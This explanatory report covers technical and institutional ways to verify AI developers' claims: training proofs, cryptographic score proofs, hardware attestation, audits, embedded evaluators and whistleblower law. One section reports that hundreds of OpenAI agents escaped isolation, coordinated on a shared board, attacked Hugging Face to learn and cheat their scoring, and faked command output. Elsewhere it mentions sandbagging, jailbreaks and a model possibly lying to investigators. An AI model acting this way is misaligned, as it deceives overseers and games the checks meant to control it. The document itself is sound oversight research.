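In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed checking a training run by repeating short segments of it. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records its settings and which data it used at each step. It encrypts this log so that only the checker can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. The checker later loads one checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

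Repeating training rarely gives exactly the same results, because chips may add up the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Jia and colleagues measured the mismatch on image classifiers, using a scale on which 1 is the distance between two models that different people trained from scratch. For the smaller classifier, repeating a single step gave an error of 0.001, while repeating all 78,000 steps gave 0.955. Repeating short segments therefore works much better than a complete re-run, which would be nearly worthless as evidence because its result would differ from an honest developer's model almost as much as a model someone else had trained from scratch.

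Saving checkpoints more often also reduces the checker's work. The classifiers took 390 steps to go through their data once. If the developer saves a checkpoint every 39 steps and the checker repeats one 39-step segment from each pass, the check takes about 10% as much computation as the original training. But the developer has to store ten times as many checkpoints as it would with one per pass.

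A training run can sometimes be repeated exactly. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) reports that training runs with the same random seed had identical fingerprints on two machines after 199 steps. But *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes runs that came out slightly different despite having the same starting model, seed and division of work among chips. In general, the checker has to tolerate some error, and *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that several different checkpoints may fall within the same tolerance.

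Researchers soon found ways to fake the training logs used in proof-of-learning, as *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes. Broadly, the forgeries relied on the developer's freedom to choose the starting weights and arrange the data so that training appeared to produce the model the forger wanted.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a design that removes much of a developer's freedom to forge training records. The developer hashes every item in its dataset and combines the hashes into a random seed, which determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one item changes both, so a forger can't tailor data to a particular point in training.

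They also added a test of whether the model trained on the listed data. A language model temporarily does better on text it has just seen, so its performance on each segment's text should jump at the next checkpoint. Running these tests on 1% of the data takes about 1.3% of the original training compute, plus the compute needed to repeat any suspicious segments. The team trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on 8.8 billion tokens and examined public checkpoints of models with up to a billion parameters. In trials with 20 random seeds, the test consistently distinguished segments trained on all the listed data from those in which the developer had skipped as little as 5% of it.

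Secret additions to the training data are harder to catch, because the checker can't test for text they don't know about. When the researchers added computer code amounting to 5% of one segment's data, the memory test didn't detect it. But the weights had changed suspiciously much during that segment, and repeating the segment's training revealed the addition. Smaller additions would go undetected, so this method could not settle whether OpenAI trained GPT-4o on O'Reilly's books.

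The design also does not cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates training data as it trains and the developer can't fix the order of that data in advance. This is a large gap for current models. The checker also sees all the data, code and weights, so Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust.

### How many segments to check

If a fraction f of the segments is false and the checker picks k of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false segment is

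1 − (1 − f)^k

| Share of segments that are false | 10 checks | 100 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

The length of the run barely affects these figures, so the longer the run, the smaller the share of its segments that needs checking. Three hundred checks cover 30% of a run with 1,000 segments but only 3% of a run with 10,000. At frontier scale, even 3% is a lot of compute. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, it is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about four-fifths of what DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3.

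The formula holds only if the checker chooses the segments after the developer has committed to its log, and if a false segment always fails. If only half of the false segments fail, 300 checks catch a developer that falsified 1% of its segments 78% of the time instead of 95%. If rounding errors cause one in 1,000 of an honest developer's segments to fail, 300 checks will produce at least one false alarm 26% of the time. After a single failure, a regulator should therefore repeat the segment and its neighbours before accusing the developer.

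Random checks are least useful when a small falsehood matters a great deal. A developer that used a banned dataset in one segment out of 10,000 would have a 97% chance of passing 300 random checks. Jia and colleagues repeat the segments in which the weights changed most, and Choi and colleagues use their tests that need little compute to decide where to look. Either approach may catch more than random checks, but a forger who knows how the checks are targeted can try to avoid them.

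### Zero-knowledge proofs of a test score

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing private numbers such as a model's weights. The developer commits to the weights and converts the model's arithmetic into a long list of equations. It then generates a proof that weights matching the commitment satisfy all the equations. The checker can verify the proof much faster than the developer can produce it.

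South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied this to a range of small models. Proving one token of output from a language model with 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds (46 minutes). At that rate, proving the answers to 100 multiple-choice questions, at one token each, would take more than three days unless the developer ran the proofs in parallel. Verifying the proofs would take less than five minutes.

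South and colleagues suggest that the developer answer customers immediately and prove the answers later. A customer could also pick an answer at random and demand a proof that it came from the model with the published score. This would catch a company that advertises one model's score and serves another model, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick.

Proving has become far faster since then. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. It proved nearly three trillion of the model's own arithmetic operations per second, compared with about 18,000 for the earlier software, though on different hardware. Proving a test with 1,000 answers of that length would take Sable about 26 hours and cost $64 at Solberg's prices. The checker would need to download about 140 gigabytes of proofs and spend five hours verifying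 them on a single processor core. Solberg puts the protocol's error at 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one in 10³¹, under stated cryptographic assumptions.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, which is a serious drawback for closed models. Solberg calculates that a developer would leak its weights after about 20,000 proofs. The score Sable proves is also for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which chooses the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A developer would have to sell this converted version for the proof to cover its product.

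Anthropic has built a system, FlashProve, that hides the weights. According to Solberg, it can prove outputs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters and uses 16 billion of them for each token. By default, each proof checks only the one token that follows a 1,024-token passage. FlashProve competes with Solberg's own system, but he acknowledges that its proofs are much smaller and hide more.

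A developer could still train on the test questions and then prove the resulting high score. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by having the developer commit to its weights before an auditor chooses the questions. The developer then proves its score on those questions without revealing the weights. The reported proof time was 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, but the researchers timed the main operations separately and did not time a complete proof.

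This order does not prevent selective reporting. A developer could commit to 27 variants, as many as Meta tested on the Arena, and publish only the best proof. The auditor would notice only if they knew about every commitment.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Proving a training run takes much more computation, because each step includes computing how to change every weight. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system, Kaizen, that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a fairly small image classifier. At that speed, proving the 78,000 steps in Jia and colleagues' experiment would take more than two years. This is why Liang and colleagues prove what a finished checkpoint can do and leave out how the developer trained it.

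*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) takes a different shortcut by covering only LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each step took between 17 and 31 seconds to prove, depending on the size of the add-on, so 10,000 steps would take at least 47 hours. Verifying the final proof took about a fifth of a second. A company could use this to show that it had fine-tuned a model only on approved data, but the proof would not show what data the original model was trained on.

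### Attestation from secure hardware

An attestation is a signed statement by a secure chip about which program it ran and on which inputs. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used attestations to test a model when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. The secure environment first proves which software it has loaded. The developer then sends it the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and scoring code. The environment runs the test and publishes the score with a signature that ties it to the hashes of the model, the questions and the code.

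The developer never sees the private questions, which it could see in an ordinary re-test, and the auditor never sees the weights. Customers can later ask for an attestation that the answers they receive come from the model that got the published score.

Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed copy of Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's cloud, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The secure environment had no GPU, so it processed only 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 48 times the GPU price of 12 cents. Sable's proofs cost about $1.56 for the same number of tokens, with a model four times larger, but they don't protect the weights. Compression lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 58.9% to 51.4%, so the attested score was genuine but would have been misleading as a description of the full model.

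Newer hardware should reduce both problems. Schnabl and colleagues expect secure GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still said secure GPU computing was limited to one chip at a time, which would rule out most frontier models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), from August, describes systems that encrypt the links between several GPUs and attest to the whole arrangement. That makes attested tests of large models plausible. Attesting to a training run across thousands of servers is a much bigger job, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the gap between demonstrations and production systems "substantial". It also reports that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring secure computing to the models they serve to customers.

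Everyone who relies on an attestation has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in secure chips, and an attacker who extracted a signing key could sign false results. Running the test on chips from two manufacturers would make a score harder to forge, but Schnabl and colleagues warn that it would also give an attacker two chances to steal the model's weights.

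### Accounting for a whole cluster

A developer can prove that one training run used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP while leaving another 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of fine-tuning out of its log. To show that it left nothing out, it has to account for the use of all its chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that chips issue a record of every job. If the recorded jobs add up to the data centre's full capacity, there was no compute left for a secret run.

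The sums are less precise than this suggests because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. As the previous section calculated, 100,000 H100s could perform about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. If repeated work accounted for a third of that, an honest developer would declare 2.3 × 10²⁶. The remaining 1.1 × 10²⁶ would be enough to train a model above California's threshold, so inspectors would have to measure the repeated work rather than rely on the developer's figure.

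*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out a more complete design, which Shavit did not build. Each chip would occasionally save a hash of the weights in its memory, at random times so that the owner couldn't prepare for it. The owner would keep a log of each training run, like the one in Jia and colleagues' scheme. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask the owner for the log that explains each saved hash. Governments would track chip sales so that the owner couldn't hide a second cluster.

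Large runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. Shavit calculates that if an owner has 100,000 H100s, inspectors would need to examine about 60 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 771 a year for the same chance of catching a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. He estimates that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP among ten million chips worldwide, fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency's 280 in 2021.

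Those calculations guarantee detection only for runs that reach twice the chosen limit, because a chip may not save anything just after the run crosses the limit. With the limit set at 10²⁶, a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ could easily go unnoticed. Inspectors could lower the limit but would then have to examine more chips.

The design also depends on inspectors noticing physical damage to chips, because Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections. Hundreds of thousands of the chips sold by 2023 were outside any such scheme, and many lacked the necessary security features. Shavit also knew of no reliable way to distinguish training from other work the chips do, such as climate modelling.

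Inspectors could record the data that moves between machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes tamper-evident devices that save random samples of this traffic. Inspectors would then repeat parts of the declared work and compare the results with the samples. Secure chips complicate this because they encrypt the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a recording device that doesn't require both sides to trust the same processor. The paper explicitly leaves out the problem of undeclared chips.

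### How the experiments compare with frontier models

| Experiment | Largest model | Developer's cost | Checker's cost | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | ResNet-50, about 24 million parameters | Storing checkpoints | Repeating the chosen segments | Nobody can forge the log cheaply, which later proved false |
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion parameters | Storing checkpoints and fixing the data order | 1.3% of training compute, plus repeated segments | The checker has similar hardware and can keep secrets |
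| South and colleagues | 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes per token | 2.7 seconds | The cryptography and the software are sound |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion parameters, main operations only | 131 seconds for 512 tokens | Under half a second | The auditor picks the questions after the commitment |
| Solberg | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds | The weights are public, or the proofs are few |
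| Schnabl and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, compressed | 48 times the GPU price | Checking a signature | The chip is secure and its maker honest |

Only the cryptographic proofs come with a calculated probability that a forgery will succeed. For the other methods, that probability depends on attacks that researchers may not have discovered yet. Researchers discovered such attacks on proof-of-learning after it was proposed.

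Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 training run took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and a model at California's threshold uses roughly 15 million times as much. Their tests should scale reasonably well, since the computation they require grows in proportion to the run and the memory effect was clearer in larger models, but the researchers have not shown this on a frontier model.

Experiments with proofs of test scores come closer to frontier models in size, but modern tests need far more output than these experiments covered. Solberg's longest sequence was 16,384 tokens, while Epoch AI allows a model up to a million tokens per FrontierMath problem. Many evaluations also let the model use tools. Sable can prove what the model wrote after it received a search result or a program's output, but someone would still have to prove that the result was real.

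### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof of a score shows that a particular model earned that score on particular questions, but not that the questions were any good. South and colleagues concede that their proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A valid proof of a low hacking score is still poor evidence of safety if the developer allowed the model too few attempts or the model recognized the test and deliberately did badly.

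A proof can therefore rebut an accusation that a developer invented a number, but it does little to rebut an accusation that the developer told a half-truth. The hypothetical developer with scores of 18% and 27% could attach a perfect proof to the 18%. Readers would discover the substitution only if the developer also had to publish the hash of the model it released and prove that customers were using that model.

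Regulators could make selective reporting harder by requiring developers to register each evaluation before running it. Secure hardware could number the evaluations, so that a developer that published results 1, 2 and 5 would have to explain the absence of 3 and 4. A developer could still run an evaluation first on an unmonitored machine and register it only if it liked the result.

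## What auditors and evaluators with inside access can establish

A reviewer working inside a developer's offices can look for results the company left out. In the earlier example, a developer published a score of 18% from an early checkpoint and released a model that had scored 27%. An outside re-test might suggest the difference, and a cryptographic proof would only confirm the 18%. A reviewer with the test logs could read the 27% score in them. Whether the public learns of it depends on what the developer lets the reviewer see and publish.

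### Testing, reviewing and auditing

| Work | Access it needs | What it can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | The model, ideally including unreleased checkpoints and a version without safeguards | What the model does under the tester's conditions |
| Reviewing the developer's evidence | Unredacted reports, test logs and the staff who ran the tests | Whether the published conclusion follows from the company's own evidence |
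| Auditing compliance | Decision records, internal procedures and unredacted copies of published documents | Whether the company did what the law or its own framework requires |

Testers seldom need a copy of the weights, since they can send the model questions over the internet. But they may need to examine the model's internals if they suspect it is deliberately underperforming.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, mostly tests models. In November 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it and its American counterpart published a joint report on their pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compared its abilities in biology, cyber attacks and software development with those of similar models. They also found that they could routinely get round its safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into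 answering requests it should refuse. The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had little time for testing. A test like this can refute a claim that safeguards are robust, but it can't show whether the developer ran other tests without disclosing them.

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that a model is unlikely to cause serious harm. For its review of a pilot report, METR (2025) used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, none of them public. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR described the redactions in the public version and judged that Anthropic had mostly represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. This helps ordinary readers, who can't judge the redactions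 themselves. But Anthropic supplied most of the evidence, and a reviewer who relies on a developer for evidence may never learn about a test that nobody mentions.

Evaluators can also attack a company's safeguards. METR lists two such exercises in 2026, each lasting three weeks, against the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. It found new vulnerabilities in both. Such a result would be direct evidence against any claim in a system card that the developer's monitoring reliably catches misbehaviour.

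### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed inside investigation so far followed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' private reasoning, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. They also talked to nine OpenAI researchers.

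According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to share a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test would score them so that they could cheat.

The investigators checked whether OpenAI had given them all the relevant evidence. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, covering every agent that a simple search could link to the board. METR then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript behind each one. It concluded that it had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity.

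An auditor could check a system card by drawing test runs at random from the company's computer records and looking for each one in the published results. Like random checks of a training run, this would catch widespread omissions but could easily miss a rare one.

Records inside a company can be false even if no employee falsified them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the output of some commands, apparently as small experiments. The investigators also had far more text than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data, and could not rule out that it had lied to them.

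OpenAI set the dates under investigation and agreed on seven questions with METR in advance. METR could not run the main model involved, an unreleased research model that OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. According to The Decoder, METR had argued before the investigation that investigators in such inquiries need to be able to run every model involved and search the training data.

The agreement also did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, as California alleges. METR's report could therefore be entirely accurate and still leave readers thinking the incident was exceptional. The report does not confirm OpenAI's own account of the attack either, which METR had not seen before publication and did not check.

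OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR says that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. It also admits that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its findings. It took no fee, but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. The admission is useful because an evaluator that needs a company's permission to do its work can depend on that company even if the company doesn't pay it.

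### Illinois's annual audit

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. A company that becomes a large developer after that date will have 90 days to hire one. No other state requires this, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The audit covers Section 10 of the Act in the engrossed text from the Illinois General Assembly. That section contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of risk from internal use, and the ban on materially false or misleading statements. The duty to report safety incidents is in a different section, so an auditor might not have to check it, although Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general.

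The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but can't make the payment depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could presumably qualify by bringing in specialists. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking.

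In its report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority, and disclose its methods, the kinds of information it reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

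The Attorney General can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact that version. The Act also exempts unredacted audit reports that officials hold from freedom of information requests, so legislators apparently expected the state to obtain some of them, perhaps through an order to produce records.

The Act doesn't require the auditor to re-run any evaluations. But the audit covers the ban on misleading statements, so an auditor who found the 27% in the logs would have to consider whether the published 18% violated it. The auditor would also see that the developer had ignored its own framework by releasing the model without the extra safeguards. A false coding score would probably fall outside the audit, since the ban doesn't cover it. An accurate hacking score from a weak harness would be harder to judge, because the law doesn't require developers to describe the harness.

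Auditors may learn more about the reliability of scores by reviewing internal controls. In an earlier example, the person writing the cyber section of a system card copied an outdated score from a spreadsheet. An auditor who asks how scores get into the card, and hears that nobody confirms them with the testers, has found a weakness that could affect every number in it. The auditor would still have to check the numbers to find out which are wrong.

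California has no equivalent audit. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as trusting developers to manage their own risks and disclose the evidence, while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. The description of verification is generous, since legislators removed independent audits from the bill. The report does acknowledge that California will need to strengthen the system of outside evaluators that such verification depends on.

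### Four levels of assurance

A company could call itself "audited" after three weeks of outside testing or after years of full inspection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance to help readers tell the difference. The table applies these levels to two of the invented cases, the developer that published 18% instead of 27% and the one that reported 8 × 10²⁵ operations of training compute when its logs recorded 1.3 × 10²⁶.

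| Level | Time and access | Would it catch the wrong score? | Would it catch the wrong compute figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; questions to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Only if the auditor happens to run a similar test on the final version | No, the auditor takes the figure on trust |
| 2, moderate | Months; samples of logs, compute records, staff interviews | Probably, if this test is in the sample | Perhaps, if the records are complete |
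| 3, high | Several years; every model, record and decision | Very probably | Very probably |
| 4, very high | Continuous; inspections and checks on the chips themselves | Yes, even if staff tried to hide it | Yes, even if staff tried to hide it |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the first level the highest that anyone had achieved. They recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought the third would be very difficult to achieve and the fourth was not yet feasible, partly because it relies on hardware attestation and other immature technology.

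By their rough estimates, an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level, $1 million or more at the second and several million dollars a year at higher levels. These sums are tiny beside the revenue of a company like Anthropic, so cost is not a persuasive reason for a large developer to refuse.

The two lower levels are unlikely to catch deliberate deception. They can catch careless errors, but not reliably. If a system card reports 40 evaluations and one score is wrong, an auditor who repeats eight at random has a 20% chance of picking the one with the error. The auditor would use the time better by starting with the scores closest to a safety threshold.

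An auditor can also assess a model correctly but misjudge its developer, because the public product may have strong safeguards while staff use a more capable version with fewer restrictions. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it divides its computing power among projects. They also want findings to lapse when the facts behind them change, for example when a developer gives a model a new tool. Illinois has no such rule, so a developer could keep last year's favourable report on its website after replacing every model the auditor examined.

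Grading audits by level can also give false reassurance. Brundage and colleagues concede that work at their first level would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards. A developer that advertised an "independent frontier AI audit" after three weeks of limited access, without mentioning the level, would be telling a half-truth. The levels also pair deeper access with more time, but an evaluator can get deep access without much time. At OpenAI, METR read the models' private reasoning but had only six days.

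### What financial auditors treat as material

Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing. Financial auditors decide in advance how large an error must be to matter, and often start from about 5% of pre-tax profit. For a company that earns $200 million before tax, the limit would be $10 million. Three overstatements of $4 million would each be under the limit but together exceed it, so the auditor would ask the company to correct them.

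This approach suits training compute quite well, because operations can also be summed. The closer a reported figure is to a legal threshold, the smaller the error an auditor must detect. For a report of 9 × 10²⁵ operations under the American laws, that error is about 11%. Auditors can use bills from a cloud provider as an outside check, much as they use bank statements.

Financial auditors often judge whether errors are material by adding them up and comparing the total with a fixed percentage of a figure such as profit. This method works badly for test scores. Adding a nine-point error on a hacking test to a five-point error on a biology test gives a meaningless total, and a fixed percentage doesn't show which errors matter. If safeguards are required at 25%, reporting 24% instead of 26% matters a great deal, while reporting 40% instead of 50% may change nothing. An auditor would have to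 work out which decisions the correct score would have changed. Test results are also harder to confirm independently. A bank can confirm a company's balance, but usually nobody outside a developer knows how many times it ran a test.

Accountants have also had decades to agree on what counts as revenue, while evaluators still disagree about whether a model that cheats has failed the task. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as AI systems grow more complex (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

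When a company withholds evidence that financial auditors need, the auditors say so in their opinion or decline to give one. AI auditors could easily adopt this practice. Brundage and colleagues want them to draw adverse conclusions when a developer refuses access without a good reason.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that independent evaluators would work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices, NPR reported. That wording doesn't commit them to an audit of legal compliance like the one in Illinois.

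Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Anthropic (2025) had already announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

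The Enron case supports the letter's argument. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt, and Congress later banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. Illinois bans a "financial interest" between developer and auditor, but the engrossed text doesn't define the term, so it is unclear whether a partnership like Accenture's would disqualify an auditor.

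On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Depending on the task, they can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests.

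Apollo has six people and four months to assess four claims, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The claims are that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal such attempts. Assessing these claims is much closer to checking a developer's safety conclusions than repeating a benchmark would be.

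NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. This rule could deter an employee who knows about a missing test from speaking to them. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

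OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them believe it was because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. The company disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that her team repeated a test until the model passed. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find the logs, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't tell readers what the engineer said.

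Anthropic's terms are less settled. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". According to sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, OpenAI and Anthropic were both still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement. If Faculty counts as new, Anthropic could block a critical report by a firm it pays.

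### A small pool of experts

Developers have some reason to worry that giving evaluators inside access could expose their secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. According to Reuters, one idea under discussion is to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

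That would be difficult with so few experienced groups. In 2026 METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before release, reviewed parts of Anthropic's August risk report and investigated OpenAI. In October it was also investigating incidents at Anthropic, and it now has two assessments to do inside OpenAI. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but there are too few experienced evaluators for it to hire.

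The people proposing rules for audits come from the same small field as the auditors and developers. Staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, and all three organizations stand to gain work if governments adopt its recommendations. A Transluce employee also worked on *Trust but Verify*. Another member of its writing group now works at Anthropic, one of its advisers is at OpenAI, and a third contributor has joined the California office that receives developers' confidential reports. These ties don't make their advice wrong. Brundage and colleagues also want a waiting period for people moving between AI companies and auditors, but a strict one would exclude some of the people best qualified to do the audits.

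## What whistleblowers, incident reports and compelled records reveal

The engineer in the earlier example, whose team repeated a test until the model passed, could take her account to a regulator even though Apollo could not publish it. Employees know about tests their company ran but did not report, and about colleagues who disagreed with a published conclusion. They may also know who had seen which results when the company made a statement. Suppose someone at the developer with the scores of 18% and 27% emailed a colleague before the release to ask whether the system card needed updating. That email would show that the developer knew the published score was out of date. A re-test or cryptographic proof could not show this.

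Witnesses can misremember or bear a grudge, so their testimony is often most useful for telling investigators which records to ask for.

### Who may speak, and to whom

SB 53 protects a fairly small group of whistleblowers, namely employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers*, 2025). They may disclose that their employer has violated the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The statute protects them if they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. It doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators as recipients.

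California's whistleblower protections for AI workers probably cover an engineer who runs cyber evaluations but not one who keeps the compute logs, even though she may be the only person who knows that the published compute total is too low. The state's general whistleblower law could protect her if she reasonably believed that her employer was breaking the law and told a government agency. She would have a stronger case if she could point to a missing transparency report, because the false compute figure alone may not be illegal.

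The statute also requires large developers to let these employees report concerns internally and anonymously, to update the employee every month, and to share such reports with the company's officers and directors every quarter. An internal complaint therefore creates a dated record of what senior people knew. A company would struggle to claim the good-faith exception for a statement it repeated after its directors had read that the statement was false.

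The EU's AI Office opened its own whistleblowing channel in November 2025. People who work with a model's developer can anonymously report suspected breaches of the AI Act through an encrypted website, where the office can also send them follow-up questions. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report such breaches. The directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, so it is broader than SB 53, but it may be of little help to an engineer fired in San Francisco.

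### OpenAI's agreements with its staff

Contracts can stop employees from speaking even when the law would protect them. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to government whistleblower awards. SEC rules forbid companies from impeding reports of possible securities violations, and the agency has fined companies over such clauses without evidence that the clauses had silenced anyone.

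OpenAI replied to the SEC complaint that its whistleblower policy safeguarded employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit agreements. Until spring 2024, former employees who refused to sign such terms risked losing shares they had already earned. The complaint is an allegation, but the exit terms are a good reason not to treat former employees' silence before 2024 as evidence that they had no concerns.

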